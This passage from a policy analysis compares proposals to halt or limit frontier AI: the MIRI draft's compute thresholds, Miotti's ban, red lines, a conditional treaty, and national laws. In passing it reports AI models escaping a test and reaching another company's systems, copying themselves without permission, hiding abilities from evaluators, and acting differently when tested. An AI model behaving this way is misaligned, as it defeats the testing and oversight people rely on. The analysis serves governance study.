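A university department with 16 chips could exceed MIRI's permission threshold in less than three weeks. It would not have to register its cluster, because registration is required only above 16 chips, so compliance at this scale would depend mostly on honesty. The department would need about five years to reach the banned level, but a company with 1,000 chips could reach it in a month. The MIRI ban would therefore affect many medium-sized companies and research centres, while a ban at 10^27 FLOP would affect only developers with enormous data centres.

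These times depend on the assumed speed. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses less precise 8-bit numbers and runs at half the chip's top speed, which makes it about two and a half times faster. They calculate that 16 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. A patient group could wait that long, although its methods would be out of date by the end. Newer chips are faster, but the draft counts each one as several H100s.

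A low threshold leaves more room for error about which models are dangerous, but it also means inspectors must look for much smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that most sites with about 10,000 H100s can be found if nobody is hiding them, and that smaller sites are much harder to find.

### Miotti's case for a ban in 2026

Miotti now runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. His essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) appeared in the online magazine Persuasion on 24 June. Miotti is the essay's sole author, though Francis Fukuyama's name has become attached to it. Fukuyama, a political scientist, writes a column for the same magazine.

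The US government had just begun to treat advanced AI as a security problem. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April because it was skilled at cyberattacks, and the government later set up voluntary reviews of new models and used export controls to keep some of them from foreigners. Miotti thinks these measures don't address the larger danger, which is that a superintelligent system could pursue its own aims, unlike a nuclear weapon, which people choose whether to use. He sees no technical way to control such a system, and he argues that even if one scientist found a solution, a rival company or country could go ahead without it.

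He believes that governments could enforce a ban because so few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and because satellites can detect large data centres. But he warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international agreement. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build superintelligence. He does not mention military strikes.

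Miotti compares a ban on superintelligence with nuclear non-proliferation, which many people also thought unrealistic, and notes that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the comparison is weaker than he suggests. Several countries have built nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the world has survived partly because none of them has used one. If Miotti is right about the danger, a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent anyone from ever building it.

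He also argues that no country has an interest in building something it cannot control. That holds only for governments that share his view of the risk, since a government that expects to keep control may still want to lead in AI. In a September essay, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, he urged governments to act before another warning shot.

### Better algorithms would erode the limit

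A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as training methods become more efficient, because developers can train more capable models without crossing it. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, developers could match today's 10^24 FLOP model with about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in 22 days.

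Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, which a limit on training does not prevent.

The drafters reply that officials could lower the thresholds after testing the models developers were still allowed to train, and that the limits on research would slow the improvements. But lower thresholds make hidden clusters harder to find, so the plan depends heavily on the research limits.

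Those limits may be the hardest part to check. In a talk on an earlier draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called verifying them one of the plan's weak points. He hoped inspectors could keep track of the relatively few people who do frontier research, but warned that this would stop working once AI systems did most of the research. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the leading developers' code and does a growing share of their research. Inspectors would therefore also have to check what existing models were working on, a kind of check the MIRI draft largely avoids.

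### A halt would delay the benefits

A halt would delay the benefits of more capable AI, such as faster medical research, and if it lasted decades, new treatments would come too late for many patients. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up benefits and the American lead in AI, and that it imposes costs on companies and investors. But they argue that people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones. They also note that governments impose strict safety rules on nuclear power and other industries to prevent accidents that are much less likely and would kill far fewer people.

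This reply depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a halt would reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That is a remarkable level of concern, though most respondents gave a lower chance. These estimates are also personal judgements, since there are no past superintelligences to measure.

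Even for someone who accepts the 10% figure, the case for a halt depends on how well it could be enforced. A long delay might be worth it if it lowered the risk from 10% to 1%, but if a secret project carried on anyway, the world could lose most of the benefits and keep most of the danger.

### Limits on research and freedom

The research rules would affect many people outside the few leading AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading developers employ about 5,000 researchers, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A professor could break the rules by teaching a banned method, or a student by publishing one. It would also be hard to separate banned research from permitted research, because a technique that improves a medical model may also improve a general-purpose model.

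The drafters call research bans "normally a bad idea" but see no way to stop superintelligence without one. They point out that governments already restrict some dangerous knowledge. Since 1946, US law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person doesn't work for the government. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid the most dangerous experiments with recombined DNA.

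These examples make a research ban easier to imagine, but they don't show whether a broad one would be lawful or workable. The Asilomar rules were voluntary. Scher noted in his talk that US courts have never definitively decided whether the nuclear secrecy rule violates freedom of speech. In the best-known case, from 1979, the government dropped its attempt to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The United States also restricted the export of encryption methods but relaxed those rules in the 1990s.

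Critics may also fear that governments would use the monitoring of researchers and data centres to control their citizens. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that risk and suggest limiting it with narrow powers and more transparency. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a handful of people could control a superintelligence. This argument won't persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely or far away, since the surveillance would begin immediately.

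### The missing political will

Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not exist. In their view, neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop AI development. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger.

Interest in a ban has grown since then. In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that lawmakers in the United States and Britain had introduced bills to ban superintelligence. More than 70 British MPs and members of the House of Lords asked Andy Burnham's government to support the British bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Even if Britain passed one, the agreement would still need the United States and China.

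The drafters also describe a slower route, which they present as a possibility, not a recommendation. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration that included a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services. They would then set up secure communication channels and tell each other about major training runs. After that, they would negotiate a ban on large runs and test ways to verify compliance.

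Arms control has often developed in steps like these, but they take time. If they took ten years and training became three times more efficient each year, the compute needed to match a model trained today with 10^24 FLOP would fall by a factor of about 59,000. A single H100 could then train an equivalent model in about 12 hours.

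## Charters that would limit AI development without stopping it

Many proposals would let companies keep building more capable AI as long as they accept common limits. A developer might have to pass safety tests during training, or stop work on a model that shows a dangerous ability. This would require less of governments than halting all frontier training. But someone would have to judge individual models, which would be unnecessary under a ban on all large training runs.

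### Metzinger's global charter

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger made an early proposal in a lecture at the European Parliament in October 2017. The Parliament published it the next year, and he later expanded it for a Cambridge University Press volume. *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter* is a plan for reaching a charter and contains no treaty text. Most of its 15 recommendations are for action by the EU. Metzinger counted five problem areas, although the expanded version covers six.

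| Problem | What Metzinger recommended |
|---|---|
| Countries compete by lowering safety standards | Write a European charter, start work on a global one and strengthen international cooperation |
| An AI arms race | Ban research on offensive autonomous weapons in the EU, seek international bans, and study how much autonomy is acceptable in purely defensive systems |
| Artificial consciousness | Ban research that aims at conscious machines or risks creating them, and fund research on consciousness and suffering |
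| Damage to social cohesion | Share the gains from AI fairly, and study retraining and a basic income |
| Research ethics | Give researchers a code of conduct and train specialists in AI ethics |
| Rules that lag behind technology | Develop institutions that can respond and enforce new rules much faster |

Metzinger wanted a global charter because he thought safety standards would work only if they bound every country doing the research. Otherwise companies would move the work to places with weak rules, much as they move profits to tax havens. To reduce mistrust between rival governments, he suggested starting from the outcomes they all most want to avoid.

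He had little hope for his own plan and considered seven of its recommendations, including the global charter and the weapons ban, especially unlikely to succeed within a realistic timeframe. He expected non-democratic governments, investors and industry lobbyists to block a serious global approach. The EU's AI Act has since done part of what he wanted from a European charter, but it excludes military systems.

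Metzinger's most unusual request is a worldwide ban, until 2050, on research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks doing so. Conscious software might suffer, and people could copy it in enormous numbers. He argues that nobody can estimate this risk without a good theory of consciousness, and that it is unethical to take such a large risk without understanding it. But the lack of a theory would also make the ban hard to enforce, since inspectors would have no agreed test for consciousness.

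Only a small part of the charter deals with catastrophic risk. Metzinger asked when researchers should give up a line of work, such as building self-improving systems that are not reliably aligned with human values. He praised influenza researchers who had voluntarily paused experiments that could make dangerous viruses more contagious. He did not say what evidence should trigger a pause in AI, which is the main question the later designs are meant to settle.

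### Red lines

An agreement on red lines would ban a short list of AI uses and behaviours and leave the rest of AI development to national law. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign, asked for such an agreement by the end of 2026. Its text is four paragraphs long and names no specific red lines. The campaign wants clear, verifiable limits with strong enforcement, and it wants governments to build on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments.

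Leaving the list open probably helped the campaign attract a wide range of supporters. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed, according to its launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The signatories included a co-founder of OpenAI and staff at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People who agree that some uses of AI are intolerable may still disagree about which ones, and governments would have to settle that in negotiations.

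The announcement cites agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents, but cloning is a discouraging example. Governments widely opposed cloning a baby, but some also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research. UN negotiators could not agree on a treaty, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

Red lines on uses restrict what people do with AI. For example, governments could promise never to let an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and only a government could break that promise. Red lines on how AI systems behave are harder to keep. A developer might have to ensure that its model never copies itself to other computers without permission, but the developer may not know whether it has succeeded, because a model can behave well in tests and badly later.

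### The conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would stop a model only if tests showed it was too dangerous. Two of the three researchers work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit. According to its *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the idea first appeared in Time magazine in 2024.

The treaty would ideally cover every model above a compute threshold, including military ones. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States and several other countries, would set and revise the threshold. They would test each model at intervals during training, with access to its internal workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and safety culture, much as nuclear inspectors interview a power station's staff and read its procedures.

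If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure the developer paused its work. The paper's summary gives the institutes the authority to pause development, but the detailed provisions make governments responsible for enforcement. In most countries the government would probably have to give the order, because its institute has no legal power over companies.

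The treaty sets no numerical limit for "unacceptable". The institutes could ask a developer for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. Scholefield and colleagues point to US nuclear regulators, whose goal for new reactors is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. A hundred reactors at that limit would together have about one such accident a century. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for an AI model, because engineers know far less about how one might fail.

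### Risk tiers and a joint laboratory

In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose a broader convention that would commit governments to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks and make important decisions about it in ways people accept as legitimate. They list nine possible protocols, on subjects from military AI to the concentration of power, and want negotiators to start with one on public safety and security, which could divide AI into four tiers.

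| Risk | Rule |
|---|---|
| Low | No internationally coordinated regulation |
| Higher | Licences based on common safety standards |
| Very high | Development and use only in an international joint laboratory |
| Extreme | No development until sufficient safety measures exist |

A political council would make the key decisions, and a commission would give it scientific advice. An agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and a separate body would settle disputes. A core group of countries could start the protocol, but it should eventually apply everywhere.

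The joint laboratory might calm fears that a rival will secretly gain a decisive lead, because members would do the most dangerous work together. It would also put the most dangerous models in one place, where spies would want to steal them and members would argue over who could use the results. Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for an international laboratory, so its models would face the same tests as a company's.

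Risk-based tiers would not go out of date the way a compute threshold does. But somebody has to assess each model's risk, and the result may change during training.

### Limits on the development process

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (November 2026), the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. That holds only if something changes the scores in the simple prisoner's dilemma, such as fear of losing control of the system or reliable inspections.

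Wagman (2026), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman thinks a pact could provide this confidence through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, even if the two governments never trust each other.

Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* places the limits on the process of developing and deploying frontier AI. They mainly argue that governments can constrain this process in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

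Rules about a process are easier to check than rules about danger. An auditor can tell whether a company ran a required test or waited for approval before the next stage of training, even if nobody knows how dangerous the finished model will be. But a company can complete every step and still produce a dangerous model, so such rules work only if they also require the company to act on a bad test result.

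### Bayer's organisation led by the EU

Judit Bayer, of the Budapest University of Economics and Business, wants the EU to found an international organisation that would deal only with catastrophic AI risk. Her *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* leaves out privacy, bias and market regulation because governments disagree too much about them. She thinks the EU could bring countries together more easily than the United States, which many governments distrust, or China, whose model of government many reject.

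States, companies, researchers and civil society would have representatives in the organisation. States could veto its basic standards but not its technical enforcement, and companies could not define the risk categories alone. A rapid-response body and a scientific crisis board could meet within hours of a warning. Regions that wanted stricter rules could agree on them separately.

Bayer does not call for a universal treaty and hopes to avoid the need for ratification. Her proposed organisation would enforce its rules through APIs, the connections that let other companies' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. It would keep a register of approved APIs for high-risk models and could remove a developer that broke the rules. Approved APIs might also share a web address ending, .aiapi, as many commercial websites share .com.

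This would work best against companies that want to sell their models openly. It would do little about a model that a developer uses only internally, or one that people can download and run themselves. Bayer acknowledges that developers could use unregistered APIs or closed systems. She also worries that powerful states or companies could capture the organisation, and suggests rotating seats, public audits and a right of appeal. But unless a treaty or national laws backed the register, a developer that did not care about its reputation could ignore it.

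### The parts of a typical charter

The proposals share enough features to show what a complete charter would contain, though none of them settles every part in detail.

| Part | What it settles | Where the proposals differ |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models the charter covers | Scholefield and colleagues use a compute threshold; Cass-Beggs and colleagues sort AI by risk |
| Prohibited acts | What nobody may do | The Global Call for AI Red Lines wants fixed limits; Scholefield and colleagues would stop models case by case |
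| Duties before release | What a developer must do first | Scholefield and colleagues require tests during training; Bayer would register the API |
| Incident reporting | Who must report failures | Scholefield and colleagues want reporting rules before a treaty; Martin and Kelly make reporting part of their model |
| Scientific body | Who assesses the evidence | Scholefield and colleagues rely on national institutes; Cass-Beggs and colleagues want an international commission |
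| Decision rule | Who can stop a model | Scholefield and colleagues leave the finding to the institutes; Cass-Beggs and colleagues give key decisions to a political council |
| Review | How the rules stay up to date | Scholefield and colleagues let the institutes change the threshold; Cass-Beggs and colleagues would improve the protocols over time |
| Aid to poorer states | What other countries receive | Cass-Beggs and colleagues want to share access and income; Bayer proposes no aid |

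Whether to cover military models may be the hardest question about a treaty's scope. A treaty that excluded them would miss some of the most dangerous systems, and companies could move sensitive work into defence projects to avoid its limits. But neither the United States nor China would want foreign inspectors to examine a model that helps plan its military operations.

When a developer's duties begin matters almost as much. A charter that applied only when a company released a product would start too late to prevent accidents during testing, such as the OpenAI model's escape in July 2026. Testing during training is more intrusive than testing at release, because public inspectors would need access to some of a company's most valuable secrets.

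Scholefield and colleagues would require companies to report harm caused by AI and let ordinary citizens report it too. They think people may support strong rules only after seeing concrete harm, so reporting could help build support for the treaty. They do not list reporting among the treaty's provisions. A complete charter probably should include it, because developers may learn of a flaw in their own systems from a failure in another country.

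Aid gives countries without frontier developers a reason to join a charter. Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that 37% of people in Africa used the internet in 2023, compared with 91% in Europe, which means many people could miss the benefits of AI while still being exposed to its risks. They suggest income transfers and subsidised AI for public goods such as vaccines. Governments and companies may promise more if they commit before they know who will get rich. The Windfall Clause, an existing proposal, would have AI companies donate all profits above a very high level, such as 1% of world output. That is more than $1 trillion a year, far above what any company earns today, so the promise costs companies little now and raises no money for aid yet.

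### One model under the conditional treaty

Suppose the institutes set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and an American company plans a training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP on 50,000 rented H100 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the run takes about 46 days and crosses the threshold on the sixth day. The data centre's owner reports how much compute the company is using, so the run is hard to hide.

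The US institute decides to test the model after every 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about every 12 days. The model passes the first two tests. In the third, around day 35, it answers questions about growing viruses better than most specialists. This result is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the model could help a novice make a weapon.

The institute therefore recruits 80 people with no laboratory training and asks them to grow a harmless microbe. Half may use the model, and the other half may use only the internet. The trial takes six weeks, but the training run will finish in less than two. The treaty does not specify whether the company must pause training in the meantime. If training continues, the institute will be judging a model that has changed since the trial began.

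In the trial, 18 of the 40 people with the model succeed, compared with 8 of the 40 without it. The institute concludes that the risk is unacceptable. The US government must now make the company pause, which requires a domestic law. It can order the data centre to cut off the company's chips.

A thief could still copy the partly trained model and obtain the dangerous ability after training stops, so the earlier security audit becomes very important. The company might remove certain biology papers from the training data, add safeguards and submit a safety case. The treaty sets no deadline for a decision and does not list what the company must show to restart. Presumably the pause ends once the institutes are convinced that the risk is acceptable.

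The Existential Risk Observatory's proposed treaty would pause the development of only a particular model, although the organization describes it as a proposal to "pause AI" when the risks become unacceptable. If an American company's model were paused because of its test results, a Chinese company with a similar model could continue until its own tests went badly. The American company would complain that it had lost its lead because its government tested more carefully.

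### Who decides that a model is too dangerous

In June 2026, the United States effectively shut down two of Anthropic's most capable models worldwide for 18 days, without a treaty (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary, and the government acted within about a day.

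According to War on the Rocks, it was unclear whether anyone independent had confirmed the finding or whether Anthropic had a proper chance to respond. The company said the commerce secretary's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on the use of its models, so critics could suspect a political motive. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

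This episode shows that a government can stop a model quickly. It is also a good argument for published standards, independent confirmation and a right of appeal. If a government stopped a foreign company's model this way under a treaty, the company's own government might refuse to cooperate.

Public testing bodies could provide the independent confirmation. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced on 5 May that it would evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But a government institute may be under pressure to approve a model from one of its country's most valuable companies, or to find fault with a foreign one.

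Foreign institutes could balance this if they could examine the same model, but to protect secrets, a country may let only its own cleared staff see a model's internal workings. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect the institutes to accept one another's results. This brings back the problem of trust, because Chinese officials would have to rely on an American institute's report about an American model, and vice versa.

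Even with perfect tests, deciding how much extra danger to accept in return for better medical research would be a political choice. Scientists can estimate how much a model helps a novice grow a virus, but their data can't settle whether the benefits justify that risk. Cass-Beggs and colleagues sensibly separate the scientific commission from the political council, but the council's members would still defend their own companies. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes involving a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of governments and AI companies. Such an assembly might be fairer than a council of powerful states, but governments would still control the police, courts and power supply needed to enforce its decision.

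### Writing a red line that inspectors can test

"AI must not help people make biological weapons" is a good statement of purpose but a poor rule. Taken literally, it might cover a model that explains how viruses spread. A testable version would have to specify the ability, the test used to measure it and the result that counts as a violation. For example, a developer might have to stop training if access to its model raised the share of novices who completed certain laboratory tasks by more than 10 percentage points.

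The size of the trial matters too. In the imagined trial, the model raised the success rate from 20% to 45%, an increase of 25 points. With only 40 people in each group, the margin of error is about 20 points, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere between 5 and 45 points. The result therefore does not clearly show that the model crossed the 10-point line. With 500 people in each group, the margin would fall to less than 6 points and the same result would clearly show that it did, but the trial would cost far more and take longer.

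A ban on a behaviour requires even more testing, because inspectors are looking for something that may happen rarely. If a model never does the forbidden thing in n independent tests, a common statistical rule gives an upper limit on how often it might do so, with 95% confidence:

maximum plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 clean tests, the model might still break the rule in 1% of cases. If people used it for a million similar tasks a day, that could mean 10,000 daily violations. Inspectors would need about three million clean tests to lower that possible rate to one in a million. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a question can greatly alter a model's results.

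A precise rule can also miss its purpose. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* describes a "governance misspecification problem". The term borrows from AI safety research, where a specification defines what a system is supposed to do. Lawmakers often regulate something they can measure instead of what they care about, and the article gives compute thresholds and the term "frontier AI" as examples. A red line based on laboratory tasks has the same weakness, because a developer could train its model to do badly on those tasks but still be able to help with others.

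Negotiators could reduce the problem by putting the purpose in the treaty and the tests in an annex that a technical body can change. They could also set the warning threshold well below the dangerous level of capability. Otherwise a developer might not discover that its model had crossed the threshold until the model already had the dangerous ability.

Researchers still have no agreed scale for placing such a line. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US law, calls for AI hazard levels modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Several federal agencies would publish the levels within six months, and independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. A treaty could adopt a similar scale, but researchers have argued for years about how to measure these hazards, and six months is very little time to reach agreement.

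### When evaluators disagree

Scholefield and colleagues give no rule for a case in which one institute wants a pause and another does not. Suppose three institutes test every model independently, and each misses a dangerous model 20% of the time and wrongly condemns an acceptable one 10% of the time. The chance of a wrong decision then depends heavily on how many of them must agree to a pause.

| Votes needed for a pause | Chance that a dangerous model continues | Chance that an acceptable model stops |
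|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.1% |

If catastrophe is the main concern, one vote should be enough to pause a model. But more than a quarter of acceptable models would then be paused needlessly, and China and the United States could each use their vote to hold back the other's companies. If all three had to agree to a pause, each country could protect its own developers, and nearly half of the dangerous models would continue.

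The real errors would not be independent either, so the 0.8% is too optimistic. Institutes that use the same methods would miss the same things, and a model that concealed an ability from one institute might conceal it from all of them. Negotiators could let any institute order a short pause, perhaps 30 days, and require a second institute to agree before extending it. This would limit the damage from a mistaken or hostile vote and give the other institutes time to repeat the tests.

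The treaty also needs a rule for inconclusive results. It requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it orders a pause only if they determine that the model does. It therefore does not settle what happens to a model that nobody can show to be either safe or dangerous. The UK institute has stated that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe, so if developers had to prove safety, the institutes might have to stop almost every model above the threshold, making the conditional treaty close to a halt. If the institutes had to prove danger instead, development of a dangerous model could continue just because the tests were too weak to reveal what it could do.

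## Why others prefer national rules or voluntary commitments

Many people who take catastrophic AI risk seriously don't want a treaty to be the main defence against it. Some want binding national laws first. Others would rely on voluntary commitments by AI companies, or put research and disaster preparation ahead of new rules. They share several objections to an AI treaty, though some apply only to certain treaty designs.

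### Treaties take years

Members of the World Health Organization began work on a pandemic treaty in December 2021, while Covid was killing thousands of people a day. They adopted a text in May 2025, but governments could not sign it until they agreed on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous pathogens. If the compute needed for a given AI ability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, it would fall more than 40-fold during negotiations of that length.

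National and state laws can take effect faster than international charters. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect less than a year after it was introduced, although the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September, and it took effect in October. Supporters of an AI treaty can point to this response, but the convention mainly requires a country to warn others when an accident could spread radiation across borders, and governments wrote it after the disaster.

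Slow negotiation is therefore a problem for any ambitious treaty, but a smaller one for a treaty that only covers incident reports. Slow updating is easier to avoid. For example, the MIRI draft would let the head of the technical body change a compute threshold immediately in an emergency.

### States may refuse inspections

The United States and China both treat frontier AI as a source of military and economic power, and foreign inspectors could learn military and commercial secrets. The US government also opposes global AI governance in general. At a summit in India in February 2026, the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, rejected it in favour of national "AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

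Disagreement over inspections narrowed the nuclear test ban of 1963. Early that year the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections annually to enforce a complete ban, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. They settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and both kept testing underground for decades. An AI treaty without inspectors might likewise cover only what outsiders can see, such as huge data centres, and not the work inside them.

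Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but thinks a pact needs only to make cheating detectable and its consequences bad enough that complying becomes the better strategy. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. If these signs showed that a dangerous ability was developing faster than the safeguards for it, developers would have to slow or pause specified work. The governments would not have to agree on privacy, censorship or military AI.

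This makes the negotiation easier but solves only part of the inspection problem. A rival might notice a jump in chip use from outside, but it would need a company's records to learn how much research the company's models do. The objection is strongest against treaties that send foreign inspectors to laboratories and data centres, and weaker against those that let each country test its own models, though other members would then have to trust the results.

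### A weak treaty may give false comfort

Governments could sign a treaty with vague duties, announce that they had dealt with the danger and lose interest in stronger rules. A treaty may be worse if nobody can verify compliance, because honest members restrain themselves while others cheat. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention that banned such weapons.

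A weak treaty can do net harm if it makes a strong national law less likely to pass. Suppose the law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 30% and the treaty would cut it by 5%. If the treaty makes the law 10 percentage points less likely to pass, the expected loss is 3%, so the treaty still helps. If it makes the law 20 points less likely to pass, the expected loss is 6%, and the world would be safer without the treaty. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers for AI.

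Supporters reply that weak treaties can be strengthened later, as the ozone agreements were. They add that a voluntary promise may create the same false comfort as a weak treaty while being even harder to enforce. The objection about false comfort doesn't apply to a treaty with working inspections and penalties, but governments are less likely to accept one.

### Early rules may fix the wrong thing

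Lawmakers who regulate a new technology must guess which part will prove dangerous. OpenAI's own proposals show how quickly a guess can go wrong. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, called for a federal duty to report critical safety incidents involving *deployed* models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. By September, OpenAI also wanted companies to notify the victims when a model breaks into another organisation's systems during development or evaluation.

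A company can rewrite a proposal in three months, but correcting a mistake in a treaty may require the consent of every member, including any that benefits from the mistake. Countries that regulate separately can try different rules and copy the ones that work. A bad rule also does less damage when it applies in one country.

This objection applies mostly to treaties with fixed numbers or lists, because a technical annex that experts can revise would answer much of it. But such an annex would not help if the treaty's general approach were mistaken, for example if it covered only large models and the main danger came from many small ones working together.

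National laws have the same weakness. In a critique of OpenAI's plan, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the United States passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022 but four years later still has no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

### A global body could concentrate power

An international body that decides who may train powerful models would control access to one of the world's most valuable technologies. Its members could use safety as an excuse to protect their own companies or keep poorer countries behind. If a national regulator abuses its power, voters may be able to replace the government, and a company can move abroad, but neither remedy works well against a global body.

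This is a serious objection to the MIRI draft, which would give the United States and China vetoes over other members' research and exports. It also applies to an international laboratory with the sole right to build the most dangerous models. It is a weak objection to a treaty under which national regulators enforce common standards and share incident reports.

Supporters of strict treaties answer that advanced AI will concentrate power anyway, in a few companies or the government that controls them. They have a point, but a global body would be safer only if its members limited its powers and let others challenge its decisions. These limits could slow its response in an emergency, though.

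### Binding national law first

A treaty on frontier AI would need national laws to carry it out, so a government that starts with those laws loses little if a treaty follows. Because many of the leading developers are American, Congress alone could regulate much of frontier AI development.

In mid-2023, Michael Frank made an early case for targeted national rules in CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*. He wanted Congress to begin with the risk of extinction, partly because both parties took it seriously. Congress could require large AI companies to appoint a chief safety officer, while existing agencies and the courts handled most other harms. He warned that the wrong rules would sacrifice some of AI's benefits before people had seen them, and could protect established companies from new competitors.

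On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for binding national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, an essay by its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026). Lehane wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress to act before it adjourned and to regulate only the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable models. Congress had not yet passed a federal framework, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

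Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) was only partly right to present this as a reversal, because OpenAI had already proposed mandatory federal rules in June. OpenAI did change its mind about some Californian bills, which it now supported because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. One of the bills it endorsed in September would regulate AI auditors, and another would require DNA synthesis companies to screen for dangerous orders.

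OpenAI does not present national law as a substitute for international rules. Lehane wrote that compatible international standards would be necessary, including standards for when development should slow or stop. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, he described American laws as the groundwork for a global framework led by the United States.

#### What the state laws require

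OpenAI wants Congress to build on three state laws:

- **California's SB 53** has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.
- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
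- **Illinois's SB 315** also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws give officials and the public information they might not otherwise get. But a developer in California still decides how much risk to accept under its own framework, and it doesn't need the state's permission to release a model. The fines are also small for companies of this size, since $1 million is 0.2% of $500 million in annual revenue.

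The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" state AI laws for possible challenge (Federal Register, 2025). OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on frontier safety once it has passed a comprehensive federal law.

#### How strong OpenAI's federal law would be

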